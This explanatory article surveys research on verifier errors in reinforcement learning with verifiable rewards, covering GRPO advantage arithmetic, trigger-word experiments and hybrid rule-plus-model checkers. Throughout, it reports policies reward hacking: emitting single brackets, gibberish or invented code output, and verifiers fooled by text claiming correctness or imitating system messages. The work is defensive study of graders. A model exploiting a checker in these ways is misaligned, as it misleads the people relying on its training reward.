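# Hardened verifiers for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks

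## How a checker's errors enter the training of a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Most open models that reason step by step through mathematics or code got part of their skill this way. The checking program, called the verifier, compares the model's answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and training changes the model so that it earns more reward. Verifiers make mistakes, and training reinforces the wrong answers they reward. Hardening a verifier means changing it so that the model finds fewer wrong answers that earn a reward.

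### The training loop and its two kinds of verifier

Training starts with a language model, called the policy, and a large set of problems with reference answers. At each step, the policy generates several attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem. The rollouts differ because the policy samples its words with some randomness. The verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0. An update then makes high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and training continues with new problems. The policy has no access to the reference answer, and the verifier usually ignores the reasoning, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning gets full reward.

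*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) divides verifiers for mathematics into two types. A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. It is strict and takes little compute, but it can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". A model-based verifier is a second language model that compares the answer with the reference and judges whether they match. It handles unusual phrasing, but it can be manipulated into accepting wrong answers.

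Either kind of verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that are accepted. Huang and colleagues ran three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model and found precision above 99% for all three. Average recall was only 86%, so about one correct answer in seven received no reward.

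Precision depends on the policy as well as the verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy gets 500 of 1,000 problems right, the verifier accepts 450 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, for a precision of 98%. If the policy gets only 50 of 1,000 harder problems right, the same verifier accepts 45 correct answers and 19 wrong ones, and its precision falls to 70%.

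### What one false positive does to an update

Many RLVR systems compute their updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath paper. GRPO scores each rollout against the other rollouts for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size sets how hard the update pushes.

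When a policy samples eight rollouts on a problem it cannot solve, all eight are wrong, and a perfect verifier gives each a reward of zero. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one rollout, the mean reward becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The accepted rollout then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. Training now reinforces a wrong rollout, and the group contains no correct one to counteract it.

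Suppose four of the eight rollouts on a problem of medium difficulty are correct. With a perfect verifier, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, the five accepted rollouts each get about +0.77 and the three rejected ones about −1.29. The mistake still does harm, because it reinforces a wrong answer and reduces the advantage of each correct one by almost a quarter. But the wrong answer's advantage is less than a third of what it was on the unsolved problem, and four correct answers are reinforced along with it.

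If the verifier accepts a share *a* of the group, each accepted rollout has an advantage of √((1 − *a*)/*a*), which grows as acceptance gets rarer. This is useful when the rare accepted answer is correct, but a wrong answer that is accepted gets the same advantage. False positives therefore have the strongest effect on problems that the policy cannot yet solve. These problems also produce more wrong answers, and so more chances for a false positive. At a false-positive rate of 2%, with independent errors, a group of eight wrong answers has a 15% chance of containing at least one that the verifier accepts.

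Variants of GRPO reduce the effect but don't remove it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, describes two of them. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, which leaves the false positive with an advantage of +0.875 on the unsolved problem and +0.375 on the middling one. DAPO discards groups in which all rollouts have the same reward, but a single false positive keeps an all-wrong group in the batch.

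### Random errors and the index J

How much damage should a given error rate do over a whole run? The simplest model treats the verifier as a faulty wire that flips some verdicts at random. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that the average reward is then a straight-line function of the truth:

expected reward = false-positive rate + J × true correctness

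where true correctness is 1 or 0 and J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. Statisticians know J as Youden's index. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8.

The first term is the same for every rollout, so it vanishes when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving only the gap between correct and wrong answers, which is J. Random errors therefore shrink the learning signal without changing its direction, and Cai and colleagues note that a positive factor of this kind can be absorbed into the learning rate. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a resulting gap in advantage of J/σ.

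Rad and colleagues derive three regimes from this. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, but more slowly than under a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the policy drifts. If J is negative, wrong answers receive higher rewards than correct ones on average, and training makes the policy worse. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems in groups of eight rollouts, with verdicts flipped at chosen rates. The untrained model solved about 13% of the validation problems at the first attempt. Training without flipped verdicts raised this to 20.8%, and training at J = 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. Training at J = 0 left it at 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

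According to the theory, noise changes the speed of learning but not the final result. The experiment gives weaker support for the claim about the final result, because the runs stopped after two passes through the data, and Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where longer runs would end. Even within those two passes, J alone did not determine the outcome. At J = 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% with a verifier that made only false negatives and 14.6% with one that made only false positives.

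Real verifiers have J well above zero. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on the MATH-500 benchmark, where a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, and a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. These rates give J of about 0.90 and 0.50, respectively. Under the random-error model, both should train a good policy, though training with the language-model verifier should take longer.

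### Why J fails when errors depend on the response

The forecast assumes that a verifier's error rate may differ between correct and incorrect answers but does not otherwise depend on the response. Cai and colleagues state this assumption and say that real verifiers violate it, for instance when a stock phrase makes acceptance more likely.

Suppose a verifier accepts any response containing a certain word, and the policy uses that word in 1% of its wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, but the error no longer cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. If two wrong rollouts are in the same group and only one contains the word, that one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, so the update makes the word more common. The false-positive rate rises as the word spreads, and once every response contains it, the verifier accepts everything and J is zero. The original J of 0.99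 was accurate only for the policy's early outputs.

A checker's error is exploitable when some feature of the response triggers it and the policy produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors give the policy nothing to learn, and many real errors fall between these two cases. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) measured verdicts on groups of eight rollouts from Qwen2.5 models and found that errors cluster within a group, since answers to the same problem tend to take the same form and so trigger the same faulty rule. Gupta and Joshi put the correlation at 0.53 and caution that shared difficulty may account for part of it. Such clustering violates the independence assumption without giving the policy an error to exploit. Some studies also find that imperfect rewards do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang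 (2026) found that wrong programs received reward from weak unit tests but did not become more common.

### An experiment with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compare random and exploitable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. These sums are easy to check exactly, so the researchers always had an oracle reward, a trusted verdict on the same rollouts. They planted one fault at a time in the checker and used DAPO to train two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on its verdicts. Training ran for up to 500 steps, with 64 problems per step and four rollouts per problem. They then tested each model on 500 new problems. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

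| Fault planted in the exact checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
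| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The Qwen model's score fell by 3.4 points when the checker accepted a random half of all wrong answers, but its performance collapsed when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing one particular word. The false-positive rate at the start of training did not predict this collapse, which occurred even when that rate was very low.

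False negatives did much less damage, even when they followed a pattern, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated words that kept the language detector from identifying its responses as English. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

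The "Certainly" runs plateaued at 64.3%. The model learned to open with the word and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Once nearly every rollout opened that way, nearly every rollout earned a reward of 1, so the rewards within each group became uniform and learning stopped. The model had not learned very much by then. The untrained Qwen model scores 20.6% at the sampling temperature used in training but 53.3% at a lower, less random one, so much of the rise to 64.3% may have come from the policy becoming less erratic.

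With "python", the model wrote tidy Python code that it couldn't run and made up the output, rather than adding the word to an otherwise normal solution. One response gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637. These rollouts scored higher than ones that did the arithmetic by hand, so the model stopped doing the arithmetic as training went on.

### What decides between plateau and collapse

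Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with two quantities. The first is how often the trigger appears in the policy's outputs before training. The second, which they call conditional advantage, is the average advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger, as scored by the oracle. It is positive when outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the rest and negative when they tend to be worse. It does not measure how much the faulty verifier rewards the trigger.

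To test the idea, researchers collected three-word phrases from the OLMo model's outputs, planted each as a trigger, and trained one model per phrase. Four cases show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Share of initial outputs | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
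| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

A phrase that tends to appear in good work leads to a plateau even if it is rarer at first, because it becomes more common as the good work spreads. A common phrase that tends to appear in bad work leads to collapse. The model trained on "reason step by", for example, ended up repeating its instructions over and over and never answered. A rarer phrase that tends to appear in bad work does no harm, because it fades before training can reinforce it. Every phrase in the experiment appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial outputs, so "rare" is relative here.

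How reliably the checker rewards the trigger also matters, and Egashira and colleagues varied this separately. When "python" received its false reward 80% of the time, training was long delayed but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learned almost as well as with a clean checker. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity uses only the oracle's verdicts, so it cannot depend on how often the trigger is rewarded. A likely reason is that a correct answer always receives a reward of 1, while the trigger averages 0.5, so the policy does better with correct answers as long as it can find them at all. If this carries over to real verifiers, a defence can miss some instances of a trick as long as the trick yields less reward on average than solving the problem. That is much harder to arrange on problems the policy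 never solves.

An error can also have a pattern that the policy rarely triggers. When the checker accepted any response whose length fell within a narrow band, most of the policy's responses fell outside it, and training was only slower. Whether an error is triggered also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the base models did not affect it.

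These results come from faults planted in one arithmetic task, with models small enough to train many times, but Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. A real verifier will have several faults at once, and its designer will not have a list of what triggers them.

### The same wrong answer on many problems

The verifier accepts "Certainly" and "python" on every problem, a property the experiment did not vary. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) isolated that property in a setting small enough to compute exactly. A tiny network learned 64 single-digit multiplications, and the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each. This kept the false-positive rate fixed while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

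When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training suppressed these errors. They fell from 12.8% of accepted responses in the starting model to 2.5% at the end, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the errors ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%. The results differ because all the problems update the same weights, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem raises its probability on every problem, and rejecting it lowers that probability. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the effect disappeared.

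The ten runs averaged 16.0% but ranged from 2% to 56%. Whether errors rose above their starting level depended on the learning rate, but the direction of the comparison was the same at every learning rate at which training converged. In a wider sweep, the degree of sharing explained 43% of the variation in how far errors grew or shrank relative to correct answers, while the false-positive rate explained 12%. Training on other problems removes a trick that works on only one problem, but not a trick that works on all of them.

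### What a hardened verifier has to do

Lowering the false-positive rate is not a sufficient goal by itself. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from their verifier and found that the resulting policies differed in true accuracy by up to 38 points. The errors worth removing are those that the policy can trigger reliably and on many problems.

A verifier's errors are hard to find before training. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers with better accuracy on a fixed set of answers were sometimes easier to exploit in training, and a fixed set cannot contain responses that the policy has not yet learned to write. The training record doesn't reveal the errors either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, the complete record of prompts, responses and verdicts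 looks the same as it would if every accepted answer were correct. Suppose such a verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. Reward goes up, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 40%. This is reward hacking, and detecting it requires correctness labels from outside the verifier.

A hardened verifier has to keep exploitable false positives low as the policy's outputs change, while still accepting nearly all correct answers, including oddly written ones. Strictness alone isn't enough, because a verifier that rejects everything has no false positives but has a J of zero and provides no training signal. In mathematics, rule-based checkers already come close to meeting the requirement on false positives, but they reject about 14% of correct answers.

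## A rule-based checker backed by a model

A hybrid pipeline adds a language model to the rule-based checker. Answers that the rules accept are rewarded immediately, while the model compares the rejected ones with the reference and decides their reward. Huang and colleagues designed their pipeline this way to recover correct answers that the rules reject while keeping the rules' precision, and they trained several policies with it.

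### Which correct answers the rules reject

Huang and colleagues drew problems from four datasets used to train mathematical reasoning, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label each answer as correct or wrong. Two human annotators checked 200 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The average recall of 86% matches the results for only one of the three rule-based checkers, the one in the VERL training library. The Qwen-Math checker averaged 92%, and the Hugging Face checker, which the hybrid uses, averaged 93%.

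Many of the rejected answers differ from the reference only in how they are written. For example, the rules rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. They also rejected n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 when the reference was C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose four items from n.

Recall was lower on harder and more varied problems. The Hugging Face checker accepted 95% of correct answers on MATH, an older and simpler dataset, and 88% on the newer Skywork-OR1. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, it accepted 47%.

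Recall also fell as the models producing the answers got stronger. The same checker averaged about 92% recall on answers from two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and did better on those from weaker Qwen2.5 models. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to some complex problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. The reasoning models also write differently from the weaker ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength. But if their explanation is right, a policy that improves during training will have more of its correct answers rejected.

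### The error rates of the combination

The hybrid's error rates follow from those of its two stages:

recall = rules' recall + (1 − rules' recall) × model's recall

false-positive rate = rules' rate + (1 − rules' rate) × model's rate

The model's rates here apply only to answers that the rules have rejected. Neither added term can be negative, so the model can raise recall but cannot lower the false-positive rate below that of the rules alone.

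Suppose the rules have a recall of 86% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the model accepts 60% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones that the rules reject. The hybrid's recall is then 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.60, or 94.4%, and its false-positive rate is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05, or about 5.1%. J, the recall minus the false-positive rate, rises from 0.859 to 0.893, so the random-error model predicts slightly faster learning even though the false-positive rate is about fifty times higher.

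J rises whenever the model adds more to recall than to the false-positive rate. In this example it adds 8.4 points of recall, so J would still rise with any false-positive rate on the remainder below about 8.4%. If the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, as on WebInstruct-Verified, the limit would be about 32%. Judged by J alone, a developer should tolerate more false positives from the model when the rules miss more correct answers. That is reasonable if the errors are random but dangerous if the policy can learn to cause them.

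The extra false positives matter most on hard problems. If only 50 of 1,000 answers are correct, the rules accept 43 correct answers and about one wrong one. The model then checks the answers the rules rejected, and accepts about 4 of the 7 correct ones and 47 of the 949 wrong ones. Adding the model lowers precision from 98% to 49%. In a GRPO group of eight wrong answers, it raises the chance that at least one is rewarded from 0.8% to 34%, if errors are independent.

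These rates are invented but close to those Huang and colleagues measured. Their main second stage was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with no extra training as a verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall averaged 49% and its precision 68%. Random guessing had a precision of 17% on the same answers, which suggests that about one in six of them was correct. These averages imply that the model accepted roughly 5% of the incorrect answers.

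### What the rules protect and what they don't

Putting the rules first prevents the model from rejecting answers that are easy to check. Small reasoning models tend to overthink simple comparisons, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model did badly when it judged every answer itself. Huang and colleagues report these results for answers to DeepScaleR problems:

| Verifier | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
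|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Model alone | 97.9 | 77.4 |
| Rules, then model | 98.6 | 96.8 |

Across all four mathematics datasets, the hybrid's recall was almost three points higher than the rules' recall. Its precision stayed above 98% on three datasets and was 95.4% on Skywork-OR1. On one dataset, precision fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%, but the hybrid accepted about three times as many wrong answers as the rules alone. On the others, it accepted about four to eight times as many, though the highest figure depends heavily on rounding.

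The rules offer no such protection against answers with no content. They always reject an empty answer, a stray bracket or a page of gibberish, but every rejected answer goes to the model, so the hybrid's false-positive rate on these answers is the same as the model's. When Huang and colleagues tested the same small model, it accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers. Such answers barely affect precision on an ordinary test set because a competent model almost never writes them, but a policy in training can learn to write them.

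### Training with the hybrid

Huang and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, using 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. They tested it on six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to competition questions. They then ran similar experiments on Skywork-OR1 and on WebInstruct-Verified, and tested the models trained on WebInstruct-Verified on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each trained model's score comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

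| Training data | Test | Before training | Rules alone | Hybrid without hacking | Hybrid that ended in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, training with the rules alone raised the average by 14 points. The second stage added 2.3 points but took about a quarter more training time. Its largest gain was on AIME 2024, where the score rose from 15.3 to 20.4.

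The size of the benefit depends on how the answers are graded. Rules also graded these benchmarks, and in the paper's 2025 version Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the answers as well. On Minerva Math, the hybrid led by 3.7 points under rule-based grading but trailed by 3.3 under GPT-4o. The AMC 2023 result is noisy because that version scored only one sample per problem. Over the other five benchmarks, the hybrid's average lead was 2.4 points with rules and 0.9 with GPT-4o, and the smaller lead is too small to establish that the hybrid is better.

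The run that ended in hacking used the same pipeline and the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Huang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the model to give shorter and more focused judgements. On the answers the rules rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. The rough calculation used earlier again gives a false-positive rate of about 5%, so this verifier has a higher J than the one used to train the policy successfully.

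The researchers had GPT-4o regrade rollouts for 1,000 sampled training problems at each saved checkpoint. For about 450 iterations, the pipeline's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's oracle reward. Then the pipeline's reward rose sharply but the oracle reward did not, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long meaningless text. The fine-tuned model accepted these answers although the rules rejected them.

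The score of 55.6 doesn't reflect this collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint. In the 2025 version, with the noisier AMC score, the same run averaged 58.1 against the successful hybrid's 58.3, so someone comparing only the best scores would have seen no reason to avoid this verifier.

The other two datasets gave similar results. On Skywork-OR1, the reward from the fine-tuned model diverged from the oracle at about step 400, and even the best checkpoint scored below the run that used only rules. On WebInstruct-Verified, they diverged after about 200 steps, and the best trained checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model. The rules had much lower recall on this dataset, so more of the reward depended on the model's verdicts. This may explain why the hacking started sooner, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

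The successful hybrids in these two replications used a different second stage, general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers in many subjects. It had also done well on DeepScaleR, with an average of 57.0. The replications therefore support the two-stage design, but they do not show that the original small model would be safe on other data. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 3.6-point gain there is about seven questions.

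A run can succeed even when the verifier has flaws the policy could exploit. The untuned model accepted more than a fifth of the empty and gibberish answers in the separate test, yet the run that used it showed no hacking. The policy may not have produced such answers often enough for training to reinforce them, and a longer run or a different starting model could change that. A discriminative second stage, which gives its verdict without written reasoning, also stayed consistent with the oracle in this pipeline.

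### TinyV

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, built a similar pipeline around a different set of rules, Prime Verifier. They began by auditing its rejections. A reasoning model answered problems from the Big-Math dataset four times each, and the rules rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models then regraded those answers, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this test, 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

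The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the rules' false-negative rate. Xu's team generated about a million answers, and the rules accepted most of them. The 87,000 answers that the audit found were wrongly rejected are therefore about a tenth of all correct answers, or slightly more. That agrees with the recall Huang and colleagues measured.

TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that re-examines answers Prime Verifier rejects and returns "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong. Some were real answers from the audit, which a capable model had produced in the required format. Others were correct answers that a larger model had rewritten in unusual forms. This data trains the verifier to distinguish oddly written correct answers from ordinary mistakes, but includes few answers with no content.

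The TinyV paper trained two policies with GRPO on 5,000 problems, chosen because the rules had wrongly rejected answers to them. Compared with the rules alone, TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and added about 6% to the time per step.

Most of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues assembled from problems whose correct answers the rules tend to reject. Scores there rose by 10.0 points for the first policy and 6.4 for the second, compared with average gains of 0.2 and 1.6 points on the other three benchmarks. HardVerify-Math also relies on language models for grading, and TinyV was trained on labels from language models. If the grader and TinyV make the same mistakes, some of the measured gain will come from those mistakes.

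The audit helps to explain why a second stage can speed up learning on hard problems. Early in training, the rules rejected every rollout on about 50% of the problems, while the two annotating models did so on only 35%. On the 15% where only the rules rejected every rollout, recovering a correct answer gives the group a learning signal it would otherwise lack. On the 35% with no correct rollout, any answer that a second stage accepts is wrong.

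Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so its J can't be calculated. The training gains suggest that TinyV's errors did little harm during those runs, but they don't show what would happen if a policy began to produce empty or meaningless answers.

Gupta and Joshi also describe a more limited use for a second model. It checks only about 10% of the answers the rules reject, to estimate how often the rules reject correct ones. Training then corrects its updates for that rate. If the model's verdicts are used only for this estimate, an answer that fools the model distorts the correction but isn't itself rewarded. With real verifiers, corrections for known error rates gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over rule rewards, but no one has tested them against a false positive that the policy can exploit.

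### Requiring both stages to accept

The reverse arrangement gives a reward only when the rules and the model both accept an answer. A wrong answer must pass both checks to be rewarded, so the false-positive rate can't exceed that of either stage. An empty answer, for example, fails the rules and gets no reward even if the model would have accepted it.

This protection costs recall. Every oddly written correct answer that the rules reject stays rejected, and the model can now reject some of the answers that the rules had accepted. The loss follows from the recall of the two stages and of the ordinary hybrid:

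recall when both must accept = rules' recall + model's recall − hybrid's recall

With the DeepScaleR figures for the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, this gives a recall of 93.5 + 77.4 − 96.8, or about 74%, so more than a quarter of correct answers would receive no reward. With general-verifier as the second stage, recall would be about 91%, so the loss in recall depends heavily on how well the second-stage model handles easy cases.

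Requiring both the rules and a model to accept an answer gains little in mathematics. On DeepScaleR, only about one in 200 of the answers that the rules accepted was wrong, and the added model could at most remove those errors. Requiring two acceptances makes more sense when each verifier alone would accept many wrong answers. The TinyV audit used it in that way, with two language models as the judges. When they rejected a correct answer, the only effect was to make the audit's count too low. In training, the same mistake withholds a reward the policy earned, and on a hard problem that answer may have been the only correct one in its group of rollouts.

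## Verifier models fine-tuned to grade answers

The second stage of a hybrid pipeline can be an ordinary language model, but several groups have fine-tuned models specifically to grade answers. These verifiers tend to judge real answers more accurately than ordinary models of similar size. A more accurate verifier is not necessarily more resistant to reward hacking, and in one well-documented case resistance fell as accuracy improved.

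### How a specialized verifier is made

Each training example contains a question, its reference answer, a language model's response, and a label marking the response correct or wrong. The labels come from a stronger model, people, or both. Fine-tuning trains a smaller model to give verdicts that match the labels. A generative verifier learns to write its reasoning before the verdict, while a discriminative verifier learns to give the verdict directly.

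*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of 14 discriminative verifiers with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each verifier reads the whole response and finds the final answer itself. The team collected about 190,000 responses from 19 models on 24 question sets and chose 36,941 for training. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, using a different prompt each time, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and every response whose two labels differed. The team then added variants, such as the same mathematical answer in several equivalent forms, which brought the total to 43,204. On test examples labelled by people, every verifier scored above 95% accuracy, both on question sets used in training and on seven that were not.

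*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on difficult cases. The team collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models, had three Qwen2.5 models judge each one, and discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the rest with several prompts, and its consistent verdicts became the training labels. People labelled the cases still in dispute, mainly for a test set called VerifierBench. The team also added rewritten formulas, which a computer algebra program checked, and examples modelled on more than 20 kinds of grading mistake. The labels include a third value for invalid responses, such as ones that break off midway.

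Discarding unanimous cases may have a drawback, because it removes the mistakes that related models share along with the easy cases. If all three Qwen models grade a meaningless answer as correct, the example drops out of the training data.

Ma and colleagues built General-Verifier, a generative verifier, for *General-Reasoner* (2025), a project to extend RLVR from mathematics to other subjects. They used its verdicts as the reward in GRPO, and the resulting policies reasoned about as well as models given an extra stage of supervised training. Several of the successful hybrid runs used General-Verifier as their second stage.

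The fourth example is R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the second stage in the DeepScaleR run that ended in hacking. Huang and colleagues made it by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on a filtered selection of its own outputs. They took 1,000 DeepScaleR problems, generated eight answers to each with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and had GPT-4o label the answers. The small model then wrote its own judgements, and they kept those whose verdict matched GPT-4o's. Removing duplicates left about 20,000 judgements for training.

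This procedure checks only the verdict, so judgements that reached the right verdict by a bad argument stayed in the data. The answers also came from a single capable model, which would rarely produce a stray symbol or a page of random characters, so the verifier had little chance to learn how to grade such answers.

### Higher accuracy with lower resistance

Fine-tuning improved this verifier's precision and recall on real answers. To measure its resistance to meaningless ones, Huang and colleagues devised 13 kinds of answer that a verifier should reject because they contain no solution. They paired each of 471 DeepScaleR problems with one example of each kind. Some examples were symbols or random text, like the answers the policy had discovered during training. Others contained statements that the answer was correct or text that imitated instructions to the verifier.

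The fine-tuned model accepted more of these answers than the untuned one, with the average acceptance rate rising from 12.3% to 18.8%. The rate rose for 11 of the 13 kinds of answer. The largest increase, from 1.7% to 32.5%, was for text that imitates a system message. For the kind in which the response only states that it is correct, the rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

The probe detected a general loss of resistance after fine-tuning but did not predict every trick the policy would find. Random text was one of two exceptions to that loss. Fine-tuning roughly halved the verifier's acceptance of it, to 10.6%, yet the policy still exploited long meaningless text in the run that ended in hacking.

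Fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. In the accuracy test, Huang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned verifiers the question and the two answers, while the untuned models saw only the answers. Seeing the question probably helps with real answers, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that removing it makes a judge much harder to fool with empty ones. If the probe kept this difference in prompts, it may account for part of both the rise in accuracy and the loss of resistance.

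Other models in the probe also became easier to fool after specialized training. Ordinary Qwen2.5 models and versions trained further on mathematics were about equally accurate as verifiers at 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the probe, however, average acceptance was 6.2% for the ordinary model and 23.7% for the mathematical one at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% and 22.8% at 7 billion, and 1.2% and 12.0% at 72 billion. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but the largest mathematical model was still easier to fool than the smallest ordinary one.

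### Written reasoning and direct verdicts

The discriminative xVerify models were far more resistant than any generative verifier of similar size. On average, the 0.5-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the probe's answers and the 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4%, compared with 7.7% for General-Verifier. Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a generative verifier writes text before its verdict, and a misleading answer can skew that text. Second, training to choose between correct and wrong may teach a discriminative verifier to ignore superficial features, while a generative verifier must learn a much larger range of outputs and may pick up accidental associations.

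A judgement from the hacked run illustrates the first explanation. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy submitted a single bracket. In its written reasoning, R1-Distill-Verifier interpreted the bracket as a set containing 0.3 and judged that the answers matched. It had filled in the missing answer from the reference and then compared the reference with itself. A discriminative verifier does not write intermediate text where this mistake could occur.

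But leaving out the reasoning is not enough to make a model resistant. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested six general-purpose models that gave one-word verdicts. They searched for short strings that a policy might plausibly write and submitted each one in place of a solution. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, the model accepted at least one string on more than 90% of problems. A typical single string worked on about 30% of problems. This evidence fits the second explanation, which concerns training, better than the first.

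Results from Multi-sub RM, a verifier outside the xVerify family, partly support the training explanation. Su and colleagues fine-tuned this 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 examples to answer yes or no. Zhao and colleagues tested it with ten responses that contained no solution, such as a blank or a stock opening phrase. On a dataset from the same source as its training examples, it accepted these responses 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary model Su's team started from. On a different dataset of open-domain questions, it accepted a blank answer 11.5% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary model. Training on direct verdicts appears to help, but much of the benefit disappeared on the second dataset.

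### The training run with xVerify

To test whether resistance in a probe lasts through training, Huang and colleagues trained a policy on DeepScaleR with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the second stage of their hybrid verifier. They compared the training reward with GPT-4o's oracle reward at seven points in the run. The two differed by at most 0.004, and the gap showed no upward trend. At the last point, step 550, the policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, higher than any of their other DeepScaleR policies.

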